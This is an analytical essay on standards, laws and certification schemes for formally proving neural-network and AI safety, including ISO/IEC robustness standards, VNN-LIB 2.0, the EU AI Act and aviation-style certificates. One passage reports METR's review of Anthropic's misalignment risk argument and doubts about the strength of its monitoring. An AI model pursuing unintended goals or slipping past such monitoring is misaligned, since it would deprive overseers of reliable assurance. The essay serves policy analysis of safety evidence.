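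A company could satisfy more of these conditions by using a general-purpose model for a single job. EASA has studied one candidate, a system that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech. Engineers can define the range of speech such a system must handle and decide how serious each kind of mistake would be. Approval would then cover the model only in that job, and the company would need new evidence before using it for another.

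## What AI standards and laws ask for, and what a standard on proofs would need

An aircraft manufacturer can offer a proof because the authorities have written down when they will accept one. International committees have begun to write comparable standards for AI in general, and several governments have passed laws about what developers must do before releasing a system. None of the laws discussed below requires a formal proof. The standards explain how to apply formal methods to neural networks, but mostly leave developers to decide what to prove.

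### Four properties of a neural network

The closest thing to a standard on proofs is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It covers using formal methods to show that a network is robust, meaning that it keeps performing well when conditions vary. ISO and IEC are international standards organisations, and companies follow their standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

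A developer first has to describe the domain, which is the set of inputs the network may receive, using clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, these might include that faces are at least 40 by 40 pixels and that more than 70% of each face is visible. The developer can then choose among four kinds of property:

| Property | What it concerns | Example for a heating controller |
|---|---|---|
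| Stability | Whether the output stays the same when the input varies | The heater stays on for every reading within 0.1 °C of 18.3 °C |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the input does | A change of 0.1 °C in the reading changes the heater's power by at most 5% |
| Relevance | Which inputs affect the output most | The temperature matters more than the time of day |
| Reachability | Which states the system can get into over many steps | The room never falls below 18 °C |

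Local robustness is a stability property. Reachability is the most ambitious of the four because it requires a model of the environment, as do the controller certificates described earlier. If the environment behaves randomly, the result is a probability. Relevance is the least suited to proof, since experts may disagree about which order of importance is acceptable. ISO/IEC suggests they could settle the disagreement by voting.

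In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. For stability, the developer shall state the inputs and outputs covered and the property expected. For sensitivity, the developer shall state the domain and the thresholds to check. For relevance and reachability, the clauses about what to declare mostly say "should". Anyone comparing two networks by stability, sensitivity or relevance shall make sure that both do the same task, on the same domain and with the same objective.

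These are good rules, because calling a network "robust" means little without a stated domain. But the developer chooses the domain and the threshold, so a proof about a camera that turns by 0.00025 degrees, as in one of the competition's benchmarks, could satisfy these clauses just as a proof about a 20-degree turn could.

ISO/IEC acknowledges that the methods have limits. It says in the introduction that they "can have issues in terms of scalability", but also that they apply to all types of neural network. A local guarantee does not extend to other samples, and global properties are harder to write when individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning by themselves. In transformers, the attention mechanism is the hardest part to verify.

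The standard also describes most current networks as piecewise linear, meaning that they are built from operations like ReLU whose graphs consist of straight lines. Transformers are not piecewise linear, so the most widely used language models fall under the standard's hardest case. The 2026 competition suggests that they still belong there, since the winner settled only 62% of the problems about very small transformers.

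The definitions also contain a mistake. Sensitivity is the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, but according to a note underneath, a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. Most readers will guess what the committee meant, but the contradiction might cause problems in a contract dispute.

### A draft that went back to committee

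A second document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is a draft technical specification numbered 42119-3. It covers AI systems in general and describes three approaches meant to complement ordinary tests. These are formal methods; simulation, such as driving a car's software along virtual roads; and evaluation, which includes benchmarks, statistical measures and trials with users. An organisation can use any one of them or any combination, so a developer could follow the guidance without proving anything.

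The draft sets out four steps for those who do use formal methods: writing a formal specification, building an abstract model of the system, checking the model with a verification tool, and then monitoring the real system to see whether it still complies.

The draft defines soundness and completeness in two different ways in the same paragraph. Under the first definition, a sound process correctly identifies all valid behaviours of a system, and a complete one identifies all invalid behaviours. The second definition is the usual one. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound under the second definition but not the first, because it identifies no valid behaviours. If a regulator required a "sound" method as defined in this draft, a company and its assessor could each cite the definition that favoured them.

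The advice about inconclusive results is more troubling. If a solver can neither prove nor refute a property, the draft recommends strengthening the condition on the inputs, the condition on the outputs, or both, and trying again until the solver can do one or the other. But strengthening the condition on the inputs makes the property cover fewer of them. A developer who failed to prove that the heater goes on for every reading below 17 °C could instead prove it for every reading below 10 °C and report a success. Researchers routinely narrow their claims this way without doing harm, but a company seeking approval should have to report the claims it gave up on, for the same reason that it should report failed rounds of statistical tests.

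National standards bodies could vote on the draft from 18 July to 12 September 2025. In October, ISO recorded that the draft had gone back to the committee. A second final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2026), reached the formal approval stage on 6 February 2026, and ANSI, the US standards body, lists it as the most recent version. The companion part on testing, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), came out in November 2025.

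### Thresholds for statistical evidence

ISO and IEC are also preparing a statistical counterpart to the 2023 standard, numbered 24029-3. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO lists it as under development. The text that went to the vote, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is usefully stricter than the other two documents in that, for its main methods, the developer must set a pass mark before the assessment and justify the choice.

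Under one method, a network counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a set threshold between normal and unusual conditions. A threshold on the drop alone can be misleading, because a classifier that gets 60% of images right in sunshine and 59% in fog would count as more robust than one that gets 99% and 95%. The rule about when to set the threshold also has a gap. Developers who don't set one at the start must set one later, taking the network's baseline performance into account, and by then they have a good idea of what threshold the network can meet.

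The draft is strongest on what happens after the first assessment. If developers move a network to different hardware, they have to consider the effects of the new arithmetic and of any change in the order of operations, either of which can invalidate proofs as well as statistical results. Once the network is in use, they must regularly collect fresh data and check the network against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning, they have to assess each update on the old data as well as the new.

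The ISO/IEC draft compares statistical methods with formal ones and says that the statistical approaches "are not sound" but can explore the entire input space. They are indeed not sound, so a statistical certificate is not a proof. They can explore the entire space only in the sense that a sample can come from anywhere in it. For a network that takes images, any sample will cover only a tiny fraction of the space. Elsewhere, the draft warns that sampling may miss sequences of actions that lead to a failure.

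### A format for stating what to prove

Researchers have worked on a narrower problem, which is how to tell a verifier exactly what to check. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a new version of the language that the verification competition uses. The main lines for a heating network might look like this:

```
(declare-input T float32 [1])
(declare-output Y float32 [2])
(assert (< T[0] 17.0))
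(assert (>= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

Here T is the temperature reading, Y[0] is the score for "off" and Y[1] is the score for "on". The last two lines describe a violation, in which the reading is below 17 °C but "off" scores at least as high as "on". Any such reading the verifier finds is a counterexample. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved that the heater goes on for every reading below 17 °C.

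Version 1.0, which the competition had used since 2021, had no formal syntax, so different tools accepted different variants of the language. Users also couldn't specify whether a verifier should treat a network's numbers as exact or as rounded. In version 2.0, "float32" means 32-bit floating-point numbers. A user who writes "real" instead explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that its answer may be wrong about the running network. This doesn't stop anyone from exploiting rounding errors, but it records the assumption where an assessor can see it.

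The new version also allows several networks, or several copies of one network, in the same query, which is necessary for proving some properties. For example, to prove that a colder reading never leads to less heat, the verifier has to compare two runs of the same network.

Roy and colleagues wrote the whole definition of VNN-LIB in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent. But a query also depends on the file that contains the network, usually in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX, but in 2026 the subset still had no release date. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to whatever mathematical meaning someone supplies for a given version of ONNX. They point out that users need to record the version numbers of both VNN-LIB and ONNX, and that users sometimes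 fail to do so.

Adoption has been quick. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition used the new format, although tools fell back to version 1.0 for anything they didn't recognise. The organisers hope to drop the old version next year.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Article 9 requires a process for managing risks, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) points out that neither article specifies what form the evidence must take. A developer may submit a proof but doesn't have to. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires evaluations that include adversarial tests.

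Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. A company that follows a European standard recognised by the Commission is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty, so the people who write these standards will decide much of what "appropriate" means in practice. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but that November it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Levy and Perl wrote in April 2026 that developers still had no established way to produce quantitative evidence of safety. The European committee on AI collaborated on the 2023 robustness standard, but that alone doesn't give the standard legal force.

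American states have concentrated on transparency, and the three laws described here do not require developers to prove anything about a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York will require similar frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to do so.

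### What frontier developers offer instead

Developers publish arguments rather than proofs. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Frontier companies' risk reports serve a similar purpose. In one such report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

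METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their training or safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version by Anthropic, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

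A proof checker would not have helped much here, because METR's main complaint concerned the evidence about the models, not the logic of the argument. A standard form for such claims might have helped a little. A safety claim that depends on a model's limited abilities no longer applies once the company trains a more capable model, and a form could require the company to say so.

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes much stricter legal requirements that rise with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in only one of these would face light rules. A system strong in two would need independent audits and a safety case (another name for an assurance case) showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. A system strong in all three would need approval before training and, before deployment,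 a guarantee that also covers properties such as controllability. It makes sense to require less of a chess program than of an autonomous general agent, but someone still has to choose the authorised level of risk and decide what counts as a guarantee.

### A certificate modelled on aviation

Levy and Perl propose separating those two jobs into two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of input variations the system must cope with, ε. In the second, the developer uses statistical tools to show that the failure rate is no higher than δ. These tools don't need access to the model's internals.

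For an image classifier, the developer starts with an image the network classifies correctly and makes many random variations of it. For each variation, the developer records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these numbers follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the developer can use the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

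Levy and Perl apply the scheme to emergency braking in cars, with aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide this budget among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, so that

ω₁δ₁ + ω₂δ₂ + ω₃δ₃ ≤ δ

where ωᵢ is how often a condition occurs and δᵢ is the failure rate allowed when it does. If glare affects 1% of driving time and noise affects all of it, the same share of the budget allows a failure rate during glare that is 100 times higher.

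The division of labour is excellent. It forces someone to decide in public how much risk is acceptable, and it keeps that decision away from the company that wants the certificate. The statistics can't support the numbers, though. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of images needed for a margin of t at 99% confidence is

n = ln(100) / 2t²

With t at one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to check at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this inequality is very conservative, but even simple pass-or-fail testing would need 4.6 billion trials without a failure to reach the same limit.

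The limit is also set per hour, while the method measures failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about one in 100 trillion.

The bell-curve assumption is another weak point. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of exact results on the small ACAS Xu networks, in under 16 minutes. That is accurate enough for common failures, but it is hardly evidence about one-in-a-billion failures. Ordinary checks that data fit a bell curve barely test its extreme ends. The braking example illustrates the procedure but uses no measurements from a real car.

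The scheme often can't give a formal guarantee for language models. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the confidence figures often didn't follow a bell curve, as the method requires. Levy and Perl suggest looking for a related set of variations that does work, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. Like the ISO draft's advice about stuck solvers, this changes the claim to suit the method, so the guarantee wouldn't cover the typing errors that users will still make.

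### What a standard on proofs would have to fix

These documents contain most of the parts that a standard on proofs would need, though none contains them all.

A standard on proofs would first have to require the developer to state the exact claim, both in a formal language and in plain words. The developer should specify the domain and whether the property holds always, with some probability or only on average. They should also specify whether the proof concerns an idealised agent, a training method or one trained system, since a demand for a "verified theoretical basis" could mean any of them. The developer should settle the claim before running the verifier and report any later changes to it.

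Somebody other than the developer should approve the specification. Levy and Perl give this job to the authority that sets δ. Ammann, whose programme at ARIA funds tools for formal verification, notes that writing a specification involves choosing how much risk is acceptable and whose preferences count. She wants research on how the people affected could deliberate over those choices, including ways to combine preferences that conflict or aren't fully stated. Such deliberation would be excessive for a thermostat, but not for a system that decides which neighbourhoods lose power first in a shortage.

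The standard should also require a register of assumptions. The seL4 developers' published list is a good model, but a regulator would want more detail, such as the evidence for each assumption and what happens if it is false. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, so people will most need to audit those.

The world model should have its own entry, and the guaranteed safe AI framework also treats it as a separate component. A standard could require the developer to report how often the model's predictions have failed, under what conditions, and who collected the data, and to keep checking the predictions once the system is running.

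A proof must also be about the right system. Ammann points out that a proof is useful to an institution only if the institution is willing to act on it. Proofs therefore have to pass between organisations. A regulator might receive one from a vendor, or one engineering team might build on a component that another team verified. Because the recipient didn't do the verification, they need a good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them.

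This link could easily get lost with VNN-LIB 2.0, whose queries deliberately don't identify a particular network file. The user supplies the file when running the verifier, so the same query still works after someone exports the network again. But a record that contains only the query and the word "proved" could refer to any network with the right number of inputs and outputs. The record should therefore also include the software versions, the type of hardware, and a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

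Even a hash doesn't show that a company's servers are running that file. An inspector would have to check, or the hardware would have to report what it is running in a way the company can't fake. Companies may also refuse to reveal their weights. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but says adapting such techniques to this purpose needs further work.

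The proof should come with a certificate that an independent party can run through a small checker. Agreement between two verifiers isn't enough, because two leading ones once made the same mistake through a library they shared. Regulators should keep the certificates so they can recheck them if someone finds a bug in the checker.

Finally, the standard should say when a proof lapses. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever a developer materially updates a system or its domain changes. The word "materially" is too loose for a proof about a neural network, because the proof holds only for one exact set of weights. A new chip, a repaired checker or a failed prediction by the world model should also trigger a review. Rerunning a verifier on a small network may take only minutes, so these requirements needn't be a burden for such networks.

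### A claim for a heater and a claim for a chatbot

Suppose a company wants approval for a heating controller that consists of a small neural network, and another company wants approval for a general-purpose chatbot. Both fill in the same form:

| Entry | Heating controller | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in plain words | A room that starts between 18 and 22 °C stays in that range | It never gives seriously harmful help |
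| Formal specification | 18 ≤ temperature ≤ 22 at every step | *Blank* |
| Who approves it | A housing authority | An AI regulator, once there is something to approve |
| Domain | Readings from 17.5 to 22.5 °C | Any text up to a maximum length |
| World model | The room warms by 0.1 to 0.5 °C a minute with the heater on and cools by the same with it off | *Blank* |
| Evidence for the world model | Two winters of measurements in similar rooms | *Blank* |
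| Other assumptions | The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.5 °C; the network decides once a minute; the switch works | A partial list, such as that the servers are secure |
| Deployed system | Hash of the weights, chip and software version | Hash of the weights, standing instructions, tools and software version |
| Proof certificate and checker | Attached | *Blank* |
| Reasons to check again | New weights, sensor or radiator; a reading outside the domain | New weights, instructions or tools |

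The controller's proof has two parts. First, a verifier shows that the network turns the heater on for every reading from 17.5 °C up to 19 °C, and off for every reading above 21 °C up to 22.5 °C. Between 19 and 21 °C, it may do either. The second part is the thermostat's three-case argument, with the boundaries moved by half a degree to allow for sensor error. If the room is actually below 18.5 °C, the reading is below 19 °C and the heater is on. If the room is above 21.5 °C, the heater is off. In between, the room can't pass either limit within a minute.

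An assessor can challenge each line of the form. For instance, the assessor might point out that two winters of measurements did not include an open window, and the company would then have to change the world model or the product.

The chatbot's developer can't fill in the most important parts of the form, so a verifier has nothing to prove. The developer can't write a formal specification because nobody can say exactly which answers count as seriously harmful help, and it has no adequate model of what people will do with the answers.

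The developer could fill in every line of the form by choosing a smaller claim, such as that the software around the chatbot never sends a customer's records outside the company. That claim would be well worth proving. An honest developer would state it at the top of the form, so that nobody mistakes it for a claim about the chatbot's advice.

### Whether to write the standard now

An early standard could create false assurance. The chatbot's developer can already complete several lines of the form, and most of them look technical. A buyer who sees a hash, a software version and a named regulator may not notice that the form contains no proof. A label such as "formally verified" would make this worse, since few customers will ask how many degrees the camera was allowed to turn. Levy and Perl warn of a similar problem with their own scheme, where a badly chosen ε could lead to a certificate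 that shows compliance with a flawed measure rather than actual safety.

The other danger is that a standard locks in weak methods. Committees take years to write standards, while the tools change every year. A 2023 rule requiring the best transformer verifier then available would already be an obstacle. ISO/IEC avoided this in its 2023 standard by describing several families of methods and saying that new ones may emerge. Aviation waited for experience before writing its standard, DO-333, which came after Airbus's proofs for the A380.

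The history of VNN-LIB is a fairly good argument against waiting for a perfect format. Version 1.0 had serious faults, but it gave verifiers a common language for five years, and their developers discovered the faults by using it. Had they waited, they would have known less about what the format needed. The faults also did little harm, because nobody's safety depended on a competition score. A format that regulators relied on would be harder to replace, and its faults would do more damage.

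Waiting also has a drawback. Legislators already require companies to show that their systems are robust but have not said what evidence would be enough. Until someone does, companies will choose their own definitions, and "verified" will mean anything from a machine-checked theorem to a few weeks of tests.

It would make sense to standardise the form of the claim first and leave the methods open. Most entries in the form don't depend on which verifier is currently best, and requiring blank entries to stay visibly blank would reduce the risk of false assurance. Regulators could soon start asking for proofs for small controllers with a few physical inputs, since tools can already supply them in some cases.

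A rule requiring a proof of safety for general chatbots would ban every chatbot on the market if regulators enforced it strictly. With looser enforcement, developers would submit proofs of something easier. A legislature may have good reasons to want a ban, but it should write one explicitly so that voters and companies can debate it.
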